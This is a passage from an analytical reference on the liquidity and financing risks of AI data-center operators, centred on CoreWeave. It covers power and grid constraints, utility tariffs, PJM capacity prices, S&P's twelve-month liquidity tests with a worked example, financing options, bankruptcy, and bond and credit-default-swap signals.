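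CoreWeave also cut its 2025 capital spending forecast from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, according to Longport. The cash saving may be smaller than the cut, because the forecast leaves out equipment not yet in service, some of which CoreWeave may already have received or paid for. Seven weeks later, late delivery was also affecting CoreWeave's loan agreements, and lenders agreed to postpone the first coverage tests on DDTL 3.0.

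CoreWeave was apparently short of powered shells, meaning buildings with electricity and cooling in which a tenant can install its equipment, rather than of electricity itself. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said there was "plenty of power right now" and expected that to last for a couple of years, as Quartz's *CoreWeave stock sinks 9% after weak outlook offsets big AI deals* reported. Van Nieuwerburgh, by contrast, considers electricity infrastructure the main constraint in many places. Both could be right, since Intrator was describing the near future of a company that already had contracts for 2.9 gigawatts, while a developer looking for a new site may have to wait years for a grid connection. Either shortage has much the same effect on a borrower's cash, because chips can't earn anything without both a building and power.

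#### The wait in central Ohio

In central Ohio, the utility AEP Ohio stopped making new or expanded service agreements with data centers while it studied what its grid could carry, according to JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge*. It asked the state regulator for special data center terms in May 2024, and the case took 14 months. By then AEP Ohio had already agreed to connect 4,000 megawatts of data centers by 2030, equal to central Ohio's peak demand in 2023. Developers wanted to connect another 30,000 megawatts of projects, News From The States reported.

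A developer that had only an option on some land could afford to wait. One that had borrowed to buy the land and ordered transformers had to keep paying interest without knowing when or whether it would get power. This is why lenders commonly want a signed connection agreement before they advance most of the money. The date in that agreement deserves as much attention as the loan's interest rate.

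#### Paying extra for earlier power

Some developers build their own generators rather than wait for grid power. SpaceX's AI business, xAI, used gas turbines at its first large data center in Memphis before the grid could supply all the power it needed. This can make sense even if the electricity is much more expensive. Suppose on-site power costs $30 per megawatt-hour more than grid power but arrives six months sooner. The extra cost for one gigawatt is $263 million a year. By starting sooner, the developer avoids paying $1.3 billion of interest while the data center earns nothing, and that amount would cover the extra cost for about five years.

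On-site generation exposes the owner to the price of gas instead of the price of grid power. A turbine that burns 9 million British thermal units (Btu) to produce a megawatt-hour uses about $31 of gas at EIA's October forecast of $3.48 per million Btu for 2026. Each $1 rise in that price would add about $79 million a year to a one-gigawatt site's costs. The owner also has to buy or lease the turbines, usually with more borrowed money, and still needs permits and a gas pipeline, either of which could be late.

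### The cash that power suppliers demand

A utility may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on lines and substations for one data center. If the data center never opens, other customers could have to pay for that equipment. To protect those customers, utilities and regulators increasingly ask the data center's owner to promise minimum payments and provide financial security in advance.

AEP Ohio's data center tariff is a prominent example. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved it on July 9, 2025, adopting a settlement that the utility, the commission's staff and the state's consumer advocate supported (PUCO (2025) called it "a well-balanced package"). These were the main terms at approval:

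| Term | What the data center owes |
|---|---|
| Minimum bill | Up to 85% of contracted capacity, even if it uses less |
| Build-up period | Up to four years, with payments based on 50%, 65%, 80% and then 90% of contracted load |
| Length | At least eight years after the build-up period |
| Security | Proof that it can pay, and collateral unless it is financially strong |
| Leaving early | Three years of minimum charges |

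The law firm Vorys describes the minimum as a demand charge, which depends on the capacity the utility reserves for a customer, not on how much electricity the customer uses. The previous minimum was 65%. AEP says the exit fee applies if a customer cancels a project or can't meet its obligations. But Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent* reports that a customer can't choose to pay the fee and leave until eight years have passed, so a company that loses its tenant in the third year may have no cheap way to leave.

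At a hypothetical charge of $8 per kilowatt per month, a customer with one gigawatt of contracted capacity would owe at least $6.8 million a month after the build-up period, or about $82 million a year, and would pay about $245 million to leave early. The monthly bill is small compared with the $219 million of monthly interest on the site's debt. The exit fee is more dangerous because a company is most likely to owe it when the project has failed and cash is already short.

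The collateral terms could have a similar effect. According to Vorys, a company avoids the increased collateral requirements if it is rated at least A- by S&P and A3 by Moody's and holds cash worth more than ten times the collateral. Suppose the utility requires collateral equal to a year of minimum charges, or $82 million. A company with those ratings and $900 million of cash would be exempt. If its cash fell to $800 million and the utility checked again, the company would have to set aside $82 million, leaving $718 million to spend. It would also have to set aside the collateral if it were downgraded to BBB+, probably just as its bonds became more expensive to refinance. A company without public ratings would not qualify for the exemption, however much cash it held.

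Long-term power purchases can also bring collateral calls when power prices fall. Suppose the market price drops to $40 a megawatt-hour with ten years left on the neocloud's agreement to buy 100 megawatts at $55. If the neocloud defaulted and the seller had to find another buyer, the seller would lose about $131 million. Many such contracts let the seller ask for collateral to cover the part of this potential loss above an agreed threshold, which shrinks if the buyer's rating falls. With a threshold of $100 million, the neocloud would post $31 million, but a downgrade that removed the threshold would raise this to $131 million. Power companies faced such calls after 2001.

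CoreWeave's 10-Q lists collateral and obligations to procure new generation among the conditions that power providers may impose. Cash posted as collateral can't be used for other bills, and a bank's letter of credit usually uses up part of the company's credit line. An analyst should subtract either amount from the money the company could use in an emergency.

### What happened to power prices in 2026

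#### Capacity prices in PJM

In PJM, the grid that covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, customers pay capacity charges on top of the price of electricity. These charges fund auctions in which power plant owners commit to having their plants available in a future year. PJM (2026) announced in July that the auction price for the year starting in June 2028 was $325 per megawatt per day. That was the highest price its rules allowed, and the auction still fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability target.

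Modo Energy's *PJM's 2028/29 capacity auction* found that the price would have been $555 without the cap. The table applies these prices to one gigawatt of demand, ignoring adjustments for reserves. The 2025/26 price comes from S&P Global (2025).

| Year from June to May | Price per megawatt-day | Cost of one gigawatt per year ($ million) | Equivalent per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 99 | $11.20 |
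| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 122 | $13.90 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 119 | $13.50 |
| 2028/29 without the cap | $555.00 | 203 | $23.10 |

Removing the cap would therefore have cost the site an extra $84 million a year, about the same as a $10 rise in the price of electricity. PJM agreed the cap for four auctions, and the fourth is due in December 2026. Prices could rise in later auctions unless PJM extends the cap or supply catches up with demand. Companies that buy power in PJM would have plenty of warning, because they already know the capacity price they will pay until May 2029.

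High capacity prices have also made data centers politically unpopular. PJM's independent market monitor attributed nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centers (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). PJM has since proposed a special purchase of new capacity and would charge the cost to the large users causing the shortage. In September, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved only part of the plan because of concerns about how PJM would divide the costs (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’ as country’s largest grid operator delays power auction*).

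Under the version it filed on October 29, PJM would start the purchase in March 2027 and pay an average of up to $555 per megawatt-day for as long as 15 years. Companies that supply electricity to end users would have to post credit and would remain liable for the charges even if they left PJM (PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026)). These suppliers would probably seek similar commitments from their data center customers.

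The total cost is very uncertain. Buying the full shortfall of about 6,800 megawatts at the maximum price would cost $1.4 billion a year. But analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts because utilities had lowered their forecasts of demand from large users. That amount would cost about $128 million (Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The lower forecasts may mean that fewer data centers will open on time. They may also reflect the proposal itself, since a utility that forecasts more growth would bear a larger share of the costs.

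PJM is also developing rules, called Connect and Manage, that would let large new users connect sooner if they agree to use less power when the grid is short. A company paying $219 million of interest a month would gain more from starting earlier than it would lose from a few interruptions a year. But a neocloud that has promised customers nearly continuous service might have to give them credits or run backup generators. Diesel averaged $6.29 a gallon at US filling stations in September, according to the EIA. A generator that burns 70 gallons per megawatt-hour would therefore use about $440 of fuel per megawatt-hour, more than eight times the average wholesale price of electricity.

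#### Natural gas and the war on Iran

The war on Iran that began in February 2026 has had much less effect on US electricity than on oil. EIA estimates that at the peak in May, the disruption around the Strait of Hormuz had stopped 10.9 million barrels a day of crude production, more than two-fifths of the affected countries' February output. By September the loss had fallen to 4.8 million barrels a day, but attacks on a Saudi pipeline pushed Brent crude as high as $131 a barrel on September 15.

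US natural gas remained cheap because production grew enough to offset higher exports. In October, the EIA expected gas to average $3.16 in 2027, 9% less than in 2026. It attributed the year's rise in average wholesale electricity prices mainly to a severe winter storm and a hot summer, not to the war.

National averages are a poor guide to power prices at a particular site, however. If a one-gigawatt data center in PJM had been paying $50 per megawatt-hour, the 41% increase that EIA expected there would add about $180 million a year to its power bill. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that developers can train models far from their users, so they can choose sites with cheap power for training. Data centers that answer users' requests often need to be closer to cities, and a company with a long lease in Virginia can't move its chips to the Northwest whenever power there is cheaper.

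### How oil prices reach the interest bill

Expensive oil can increase an AI company's costs even if its power bill doesn't change. It raises the price of transport and many goods, and the resulting inflation can push up both the Federal Reserve's policy rate and the yields investors want on long-term bonds.

If all $32.8 billion of the one-gigawatt site's debt were floating-rate and unhedged, a quarter-point increase would cost $82 million a year, almost as much as a $10 rise in the power price. Four such increases would cost $328 million a year. A data center in the Northwest could therefore benefit from falling electricity prices in 2026 and still end the year with less cash because of the war's effect on interest rates.

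It is hard to say how much oil prices contributed to the Federal Reserve's September rate increase. Expensive fuel added to inflation, but central banks often try not to respond to a temporary jump in energy prices. They are more likely to respond if businesses and workers start to expect continued inflation and set prices and wages accordingly. Long-term yields also reflect worries about government borrowing, so cheaper oil might not lower them much.

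Oil may well become cheaper, but a company with a large refinancing due in 2027 shouldn't count on that to reduce its interest costs in time. EIA expected Brent to fall from an average of $96 in 2026 to $84 in 2027, but a month earlier it had forecast $74 for 2027. The company also shouldn't assume that expensive power and high interest rates will come in different years, since a rise in gas prices could bring both.

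## Testing whether the cash lasts twelve months, and how a gap can be closed

A twelve-month liquidity test divides the cash a company can count on over the next year by the cash it must pay out. A ratio above 1.0 means the company can pay its bills without arranging new borrowing. Analysts also subtract the cash owed from the cash available, because the surplus in dollars must cover a construction delay or a missed payment.

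The test assumes the company cannot refinance its debt. Debt due within the year counts in full, even if the company has always refinanced such debt easily, because the test is meant to show whether the company would survive a year in which it could find no new lenders.

### S&P's thresholds

The rating agency S&P grades companies' liquidity on a five-step scale, which Standard & Poor's (2014) set out in *Methodology And Assumptions*.

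| Grade | Sources divided by uses | Fall in earnings that should still leave a surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | At least 2.0 in each of the next two years | 50% |
| Strong | At least 1.5 in the first year and above 1.0 in the second | 30% |
| Adequate | At least 1.2 over twelve months | 15% |
| Less than adequate | Below 1.2 | None |
| Weak | Well below 1.0 | None |

Earnings here means profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. For the top three grades, a company must reach the ratio and meet at least four of six other conditions, such as surviving the fall in earnings, having enough room under its covenants and getting on well with its banks. S&P won't rate a company above BB+ on its own merits if its liquidity is less than adequate, or above B- if its liquidity is weak.

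Some industries have different thresholds for adequate liquidity. A regulated utility needs a ratio of only 1.1, while a property developer should be able to survive a 30% fall in earnings. The developer's standard seems safer for a neocloud, which builds with borrowed money and depends on a few customers, even though its multi-year contracts make its income look a little like a utility's.

S&P Global Ratings' *Methodology And Assumptions* (2019), a guide to applying the scale, explains which sources of cash count:

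| Counts | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Cash the company is free to spend | Restricted cash held for a specific purpose |
| Undrawn credit lines that banks have committed beyond the end of the year | Credit the company couldn't draw without breaching a covenant |
| Asset sales under contract, if the money arrives within the year | Asset sales the company is only planning |
| Share sales that an underwriter has guaranteed | Planned bonds, loans or share sales |

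Uses of cash include debt due, committed capital spending and any debt that lenders could call after a downgrade of up to three notches. They also include a project's non-recourse debt if the parent would probably choose to support it. S&P doesn't apply the scale to project financings, whose contracts already control where the cash goes, so the test applies to the company that owns the projects.

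### A worked example

An invented neocloud expects the following over the next twelve months, in billions of dollars. Its project loans cover 75% of its capital spending.

| Sources | | Uses | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | Interest | 3 |
| Committed credit line | 3 | Principal | 5 |
| Operating cash before interest, leases and power | 6 | Capital spending | 20 |
| Customer prepayments | 4 | Leases and power | 4 |
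| Project loans | 15 | | |
| **Total** | **38** | **Total** | **32** |

The ratio is 1.19, just short of S&P's 1.2, and the surplus is $6 billion. However, the ratio depends on how cash flows are grouped into sources and uses. S&P first subtracts interest, leases and running costs from operating cash, which leaves the company with minus $1 billion, counted as a use. Sources are then $32 billion and uses $26 billion, so the ratio is 1.23 and the company passes. The surplus is $6 billion either way, so it is the better guide when the ratio is close to a threshold.

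Restricted cash would make a bigger difference. If $3 billion of the company's cash sat in accounts controlled by project lenders, the surplus would halve and the ratio would fall to 1.09.

The analyst also has to check that lenders have signed the $15 billion of project loans. If they have signed only $10 billion, the other $5 billion doesn't count. The analyst can also remove the spending that $5 billion was meant to pay for, but only if the company can still cancel it.

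This company would easily survive the fall in earnings that S&P prescribes. A 15% drop in its operating cash would be a loss of $0.9 billion, and a 50% drop would be a loss of $3 billion, which would still leave a surplus of $3 billion. But lenders provide 39% of its sources of cash, and a test based on earnings doesn't cover that funding.

### The same company in a bad year

The next table applies four misfortunes one after another.

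| Change | Cost ($ billion) | Surplus left ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | | 6.0 | 1.19 |
| Interest rates rise two points on $30 billion of floating-rate debt | 0.6 | 5.4 | 1.17 |
| Power costs $20 more per megawatt-hour at one gigawatt | 0.18 | 5.2 | 1.16 |
| New sites open six months late, cutting operating cash by 1.5 and prepayments by 2 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| Project loans cover 45% of capital spending instead of 75% | 6.0 | −4.3 | 0.87 |

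The company ends up $4.3 billion short. More expensive debt and power together cost it less than $0.8 billion, while the cut in lending alone would wipe out the surplus. After the first three changes, the company would need lenders to cover at least 66% of its capital spending to get through the year.

Borrowing 45% of equipment costs is less than in any of CoreWeave's seven project loans, which cover 60% to 90%. But the 45% is an average across everything the company buys. If lenders still financed 75% of the cost of three-fifths of the equipment and nothing for the rest, the average would be 45%.

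The four changes could easily happen together, because late sites and rising interest rates both make lenders more cautious. Annual totals can hide a shortage partway through the year, as with the loan due on September 30 in the example at the start of this reference. S&P therefore also expects a company to show that it can meet its peak needs within the year.

### CoreWeave's plan for 2027

CoreWeave's results for the third quarter of 2026 were mostly strong, except for cash. Dina reported that its backlog of contracted future revenue rose from $104 billion in June to $132.5 billion in September. Managers told investors that prices had risen about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, and that older chips cost 30% to 50% more to rent than in the second quarter (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*).

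CoreWeave's operations brought in $1.98 billion of cash during the quarter. Without $2.13 billion of advance payments from customers, operating cash flow would have been slightly negative, partly because the amount other customers owed CoreWeave rose by $1.74 billion. CoreWeave spent $9.44 billion on equipment, which left a shortfall of almost $7.5 billion to cover from other sources. The same shortfall was $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $5.7 billion in the second.

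Interest is growing too. EconoTimes reported that CoreWeave expected to pay $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in interest in the fourth quarter, while its forecasts imply adjusted operating income of $747 million to $847 million. Operating income understates the cash available to pay that interest because it is measured after depreciation, which takes no cash. But the chips wear out, and CoreWeave will eventually have to replace them.

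On November 10, CoreWeave said that, at current yields, it did not intend to issue any more unsecured parent-company debt through 2027. It expected to cover most of its capital needs with project loans, customer prepayments, vendor financing and its own cash flow, and it projected less than $5 billion of new parent-level debt. Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, described customers and hardware partners such as Nvidia as the main sources of funding for 2027.

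Cape Fear Advisors calculated that CoreWeave's debt rose by a net $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, of which $14.5 billion was parent-level bonds and convertible notes. CoreWeave would therefore be giving up the type of borrowing that supplied more than half of its new debt in that period.

A rough calculation suggests that the plan can work if project lenders keep lending. Analysts expected CoreWeave to spend about $46 billion in 2027 and use up more than $27 billion of cash, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). With the $11 billion of principal due that year, the company would need about $38 billion. If the $46 billion is all capital spending and project loans cover 70% of it, they provide $32 billion. The company could probably raise the remaining $6 billion if it can still sell some shares and parent-level debt. If the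 loans cover only 50%, the remainder is $15 billion.

CoreWeave says its project loans can finance 70% to 100% of the related equipment, but the loans don't cover everything it buys. The analysts' estimate of cash use probably already counts some customer prepayments. The plan therefore leaves little margin if lenders become more selective during the year.

### Delaying or cancelling projects

The hypothetical company could close its gap by building less. But cancelling $5 billion of spending would save only $2.75 billion of its cash, because it would also lose the $2.25 billion of project loans that would have paid for the other 45%. To close the whole gap, it would have to cancel $7.8 billion, or 39% of the year's capital spending. If loans still covered 75% of spending, cancelling $5 billion would save just $1.25 billion.

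The saving would fall to $1.75 billion if customers had already paid $1 billion for capacity at the cancelled sites and could claim it back. A company that has signed a lease also still has to pay rent on the empty building. Cancelling saves the most before the company orders chips and signs leases, but managers are least likely to think they need to cancel at that stage.

Delaying a project costs the company less revenue than cancelling it, but the company still has to pay for the project later. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave cut its 2025 capital spending forecast by more than $8 billion because a developer was late with a building, and that its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, already expected spending to rise sharply in 2026. By November 2026, the capital spending forecast for that year was $37 billion to $39 billion.

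Builders and chip suppliers lose orders when a neocloud cuts back, and customers have to wait for computing power they had planned to use. The neocloud's existing lenders may be better off in the short run, since the company has more cash to repay them. But the cancelled sites would have brought in revenue to repay later debts.

### Asking customers to pay early

Customer prepayments can be the cheapest finance a neocloud gets. CoreWeave's debt cost an average of 7.9% a year at the end of September. If a customer pays $1 billion twelve months early without a discount, CoreWeave avoids about $79 million of interest.

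CoreWeave said customers had prepaid on 70% of its deals in 2026, in some cases for the full value of the contract. It expected to collect about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results, more than four times the advances it received in the third quarter. More than $3 billion of the $9 billion was for equipment already running, according to Global Data Center Hub, so a construction delay can't put that part at risk.

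But each prepayment brings in cash only once. If the invented company collects $4 billion this year for services it will provide next year, it will have the costs of those services next year but no cash from them. It will then need another $4 billion of prepayments to replace that cash. These are easy to get while customers compete for scarce chips. If computing became plentiful, new prepayments could stop while the company still had to provide services that customers had already paid for.

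Prepayments can also reduce what a company can borrow. *CoreWeave*, an analysis of the company's Meta-backed borrowing (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), found that where loan terms are public, lenders subtract whatever the customer has already paid from the contract's value. Under a 1.40 test like the one in DDTL 2.0, a contract with $1.4 billion still to come supports $1 billion of debt. If the customer prepays $400 million, the remaining $1 billion supports only $714 million. The company gains $400 million from the customer but loses $286 million of borrowing, for a net gain of $114 million. An analyst who counts both the full prepayment and the full loan overstates the company's cash.

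A company that delivers late may have to refund its customers' prepayments. OpenAI can end an order and recover unused prepaid fees if an event beyond CoreWeave's control delays the order by 30 days. Meta has a similar right, though the length of the delay is redacted in the public version of its contract. In the third quarter, CoreWeave moved $1.9 billion of prepaid money out of deferred revenue because the contracts had become cancellable. It has not disclosed any refunds, and customers may choose not to cancel.

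Customers take a risk by paying early. If the neocloud goes bankrupt after spending the money, a customer without security has to wait with the other unsecured creditors. Prepayment can also move the cash shortage from the neocloud to the customer. Meta can easily spare a few billion dollars, but a model developer that depends on investors reduces its own liquidity to protect its supplier's.

### Credit from suppliers, and Nvidia's promise

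Vendor financing lets a neocloud install chips now and pay for them later. CoreWeave's vendor financing debt, for which the parent company is liable, rose from $4.2 billion to $6.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

If the invented company got $4.3 billion of supplier credit for 18 months, it would pass this year's test but would have to repay the full amount with interest the following year. Such credit makes sense if a delayed site will be earning by then, but not if the company has no customer for the chips.

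The supplier risks losing a customer and a loan at the same time, as telecommunications equipment makers did after 2000, but it may prefer that risk to losing the sale. Nvidia has more reason to help than most suppliers, since it owned close to 13% of CoreWeave in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It also provided $2 billion of the $3 billion that CoreWeave raised by selling new shares privately in the first nine months of the year.

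In August, Nvidia announced a plan with the investment firms Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure. The plan could make credit easier to get across the industry. A neocloud could count money from it in the twelve-month test only after signing a loan, because the plan does not give any particular neocloud a committed credit line.

Nvidia has also agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers, subject to certain conditions. The agreement, which CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025, has an initial value of $6.3 billion and runs until April 2032. It protects CoreWeave against the risk that chips will stand idle after their first contracts end.

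The protection is modest for a company of CoreWeave's size. The $6.3 billion comes to a little under $1 billion a year if spread evenly over the agreement's life, whereas CoreWeave expected to end 2026 with annualized revenue of $20 billion to $21 billion. In the worked example, an extra $1 billion would cover less than a quarter of the gap.

Nvidia's commitment also wouldn't help much with a late site, because a company can't sell capacity that it hasn't finished building. Nvidia would be most likely to have to pay in a slump, when its own chip sales would be falling and it would have little use for the capacity. But Nvidia is much stronger financially than CoreWeave, and it would have its own reason to pay, since a flood of cheap used chips from a failed neocloud would compete with its new ones.

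### Borrowing on a customer's credit

In early December 2026, CoreWeave borrowed $4.35 billion for six years against a contract with Meta and the chips it will use to fulfill that contract. CoreWeave will spend the money on Nvidia chips for a data center in Dalton, Georgia. Investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for the loan, 金融界 reported, and the interest rate fell to three percentage points above the benchmark, a quarter point less than in early discussions. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) gave slightly lower figures for the loan and the orders.

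Because the benchmark is close to the Federal Reserve's policy rate, CoreWeave will pay around 7% interest. One of its own unsecured bonds, due in 2031, yielded 17.9% on November 25. On $4.35 billion, the difference is more than $450 million a year in interest.

Both rates can be reasonable. The loan has an investment-grade rating, is secured by the chips and is repaid gradually, while the bondholders have no collateral and wait for their principal. But Meta is only the customer, as *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026) points out, and the debt is on CoreWeave's side. In the Meta contract that CoreWeave has made public, Meta pays for services it receives. Unless the new contract differs, the lenders depend on CoreWeave to deliver as well as on Meta to pay.

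The lenders' main protection is control of the project's cash. Under DDTL 4.0, the earlier investment-grade loan, that cash stops flowing to CoreWeave if CoreWeave breaches the customer contract badly enough for the customer to leave, or if the parent goes bankrupt. The new loan probably has similar terms, since CoreWeave's managers regard DDTL 4.0 as a model.

This arrangement helps CoreWeave and the project's lenders but weakens the position of the parent's bondholders. Other lenders have first claim on CoreWeave's best contracts and newest chips, and the cash left over could run out just when the bondholders need it. Even so, the bonds rose in the week of the loan, perhaps because investors were more relieved that CoreWeave could still borrow than worried about who would get paid first.

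CoreWeave needs a contract with a very strong customer for each such loan, and the money pays for that customer's equipment, so it can't directly repay an old bond. But CoreWeave said this type of loan would finance more than 90% of the equipment, which greatly reduces what the parent has to contribute. If the invented company could borrow 90% of the cost of $10 billion of equipment instead of 45%, it could borrow another $4.5 billion, just enough to close its gap.

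### Selling shares or assets

Selling new shares is the safest way for a company that is short of cash to raise money, because it never has to repay the buyers. However, existing shareholders are left with a smaller part of the company. If the invented company is worth $20 billion before the sale and sells $4.3 billion of new shares, the buyers will own 18% of it, or 30% if its market value has already halved to $10 billion.

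CoreWeave has set up a program to sell up to 35 million shares, about 6% of the number outstanding. At the December 3 closing price of $54.62, selling all of them would raise about $1.9 billion. The same shares would have raised $1.5 billion a week earlier and $6.4 billion at the record closing price. A company that waits until it needs the money may have to sell several times as many shares to raise the same amount.

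Asset sales raise less cash for the owner than a neocloud's balance sheet suggests, because project lenders usually have to be repaid first. If the invented company sells chips worth $5 billion that secure $4 billion of debt, it keeps $1 billion. If buyers pay only 80% of that value, it keeps nothing and still loses the revenue from the chips.

Buildings without much debt are easier to turn into cash. A company might sell a data center for $2 billion and rent it back, which would close nearly half of the gap. If the buyer wanted an 8% return, the company would owe $160 million of rent each year. It also could no longer offer the building as collateral for future loans.

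### Renegotiation and bankruptcy

The hypothetical company owes $5 billion of principal during the year. If lenders let it pay $4.3 billion of that later, the gap closes. Lenders often agree when they believe the company is sound, because they might recover less from a forced sale of its chips than from waiting to be repaid. In return they usually want a fee, a higher interest rate or more collateral.

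CoreWeave's lenders were flexible about DDTL 3.0 in December 2025, as described earlier. S&P Global Ratings regards a history of such concessions as a good sign but warns that it doesn't guarantee more, especially for a company that keeps missing its targets.

Renegotiating is easier with a few banks than with thousands of bondholders. Under most US bond contracts, a company can't postpone payment to a bondholder who doesn't agree. It can offer to exchange the old bonds for new ones with later payments, but some holders may refuse and wait for others to accept the delay. Rating agencies usually count such an exchange as a default if investors accept worse terms mainly because they fear bankruptcy.

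If talks fail, a US company can file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets it keep operating while it reorganizes its debts. Creditors must stop trying to collect, and the court can let new lenders be repaid before existing ones, so a company that couldn't borrow before filing may be able to afterwards.

Chapter 11 also lets the company abandon leases, which could matter a lot for neoclouds. CoreWeave's longer customer contracts last four or five years, but its data center leases run for 12 to 15, according to Cape Fear Advisors. US law limits what a landlord can claim for the abandoned years, generally to the greater of one year's rent or the rent for 15% of the remaining term, up to three years. On a new 15-year lease at $100 million a year, the claim would be about $225 million out of the $1.5 billion originally due, and the landlord might recover only part of that. The landlord could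 then have trouble repaying its own lenders.

The parent's bankruptcy wouldn't automatically include the project vehicles, which are separate companies. Customer payments could keep repaying the vehicles' lenders while the parent's bondholders waited. Shareholders would usually lose almost everything, and suppliers that had sold chips on credit without collateral would rank alongside the bondholders.

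The data centers could keep running, however. Core Scientific, which operates the Dalton site with CoreWeave, was mainly a bitcoin miner when it filed for Chapter 11 in December 2022. It kept mining during the bankruptcy and emerged in January 2024, after some of its lenders had accepted shares in place of debt. Its existing shareholders kept a stake, partly because the price of bitcoin had recovered. A neocloud might find it harder to keep operating through bankruptcy, because its customers need reliable service and could leave if they doubted it would survive.

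### Would the government help?

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could make it easier to finance chips. She withdrew the word within hours, and Sam Altman then said that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that if a leading model developer failed, others would take its place.

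The argument was partly about what counts as government support. Nine days before Friar's remark, OpenAI had asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and electrical equipment. The extended credit would make building cheaper for every company that qualified, whether or not it was in trouble. In November 2025 the Department of Energy also lent $1 billion toward restarting a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. Neither kind of support would give a neocloud cash to repay a loan due within a month.

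The best economic case for emergency lending comes from Holmström and Tirole, discussed earlier. If many sound companies run short of cash at once, they can't rescue one another, but a government that can still borrow can supply the cash. Supporters can also argue that a wave of failures would slow the construction of computing capacity that the US considers important in its rivalry with China.

Opponents reply that companies expecting a rescue will hold less cash and borrow more. It would also be hard to tell illiquid companies from insolvent ones, because the difference depends on what their chips will earn in three or four years, and nobody would know that in a slump. The chips and buildings would still exist after a bankruptcy, so the country could keep the computing capacity without protecting the people who had financed it.

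Opponents of a rescue have the better argument when a single neocloud is in trouble, because a stronger company could take over its sites. The case for help is much stronger when sound companies in general can't borrow. US law has made a similar distinction since 2010, allowing the Federal Reserve to make emergency loans only through broad programs, not to rescue one failing company, and barring it from lending to insolvent borrowers.

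Even a broad program might leave out the companies most likely to need it. When the Federal Reserve offered to buy corporate bonds in 2020, it generally required a company to have been rated investment grade just before the program began. Microsoft and Amazon would have qualified, but a company with CoreWeave's current rating would not. Standard & Poor's excludes extraordinary government support when it assesses a company's own liquidity, and an analyst testing a neocloud should do the same.

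## The signals lenders watch

The twelve-month test uses figures that a company publishes once a quarter, usually several weeks after the quarter ends. Between reports, lenders watch market prices, credit ratings and news from the company's customers and building sites. Some of these signals change months before a company runs short of cash, but all of them give false alarms.

### Bond yields and credit spreads

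In June 2026 CoreWeave sold $1.25 billion of unsecured bonds that pay 9.625% a year and mature in July 2032. *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026) reports that they yielded more than 16% by November 6. That yield implies a price of about 76 cents on the dollar.

Someone who pays $76 for a $100 bond collects $9.625 a year, or 12.7% of the purchase price. If CoreWeave repays the full $100 in 2032, the buyer gains another $24. The yield combines the two. It is the discount rate at which the bond's remaining payments are worth exactly what the buyer pays:

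| Discount rate | Value of interest payments | Value of $100 repaid in 2032 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.625% | $41 | $59 | $100 |
| 13% | $38 | $49 | $87 |
| 16.2% | $35 | $41 | $76 |

The buyer earns the 16.2% yield only if CoreWeave makes every payment on time, so it is the most the buyer can expect from holding the bond to maturity.

A bond's credit spread is its yield minus the Treasury yield. In early November, with Treasuries at around 5%, CoreWeave's spread was about 11 percentage points. Subtracting the Treasury yield matters because all bonds lose value when it rises. But a one-point rise in Treasury yields would have lowered this bond's price only from $100 to about $96, so most of the fall to $76 came from doubts about CoreWeave or about AI debt in general.

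Bond prices change daily and can fall before anyone can explain why. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, reported that the yield on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15% on October 14, while its shares fell about 15.5%. They found the immediate cause hard to identify. High inflation figures had pushed the 10-year Treasury yield above 5.30% that morning, but that yield fell back by the end of the day and CoreWeave's bonds didn't recover.

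A bond's price can also fall because investors expect the company to issue many more similar bonds. According to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026), some investors worried more about how much CoreWeave might borrow over the next 18 months than about any sudden change in its credit quality. Expected borrowing probably doesn't fully explain the decline, because CoreWeave's bonds fell to new lows in late November, after it had said it planned no more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027.

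### Credit default swaps

A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. The buyer pays a yearly fee, quoted in basis points of the amount insured. CoreWeave's five-year swaps reached a record 1,314 basis points on November 25, according to *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026). At that price, insuring $10 million of its debt cost $1.314 million a year.

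To turn this into a default probability, an analyst has to assume how much bondholders would recover. The usual assumption is 40%, which means the seller of the swap would pay $6 million on $10 million of debt. The fee covers the seller's expected loss if the chance of default is about 21.9% a year, since 21.9% of $6 million is $1.314 million. Over several years, the formula is roughly:

*chance of default = 1 − e^(−price × years ÷ (1 − recovery rate))*

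Here *e* is about 2.718, and the price is a decimal, so 1,314 basis points is 0.1314. Over five years, this gives 67%. Prior's 68% probably rests on the same 40% recovery rate. The answer changes a lot if recovery is higher or lower:
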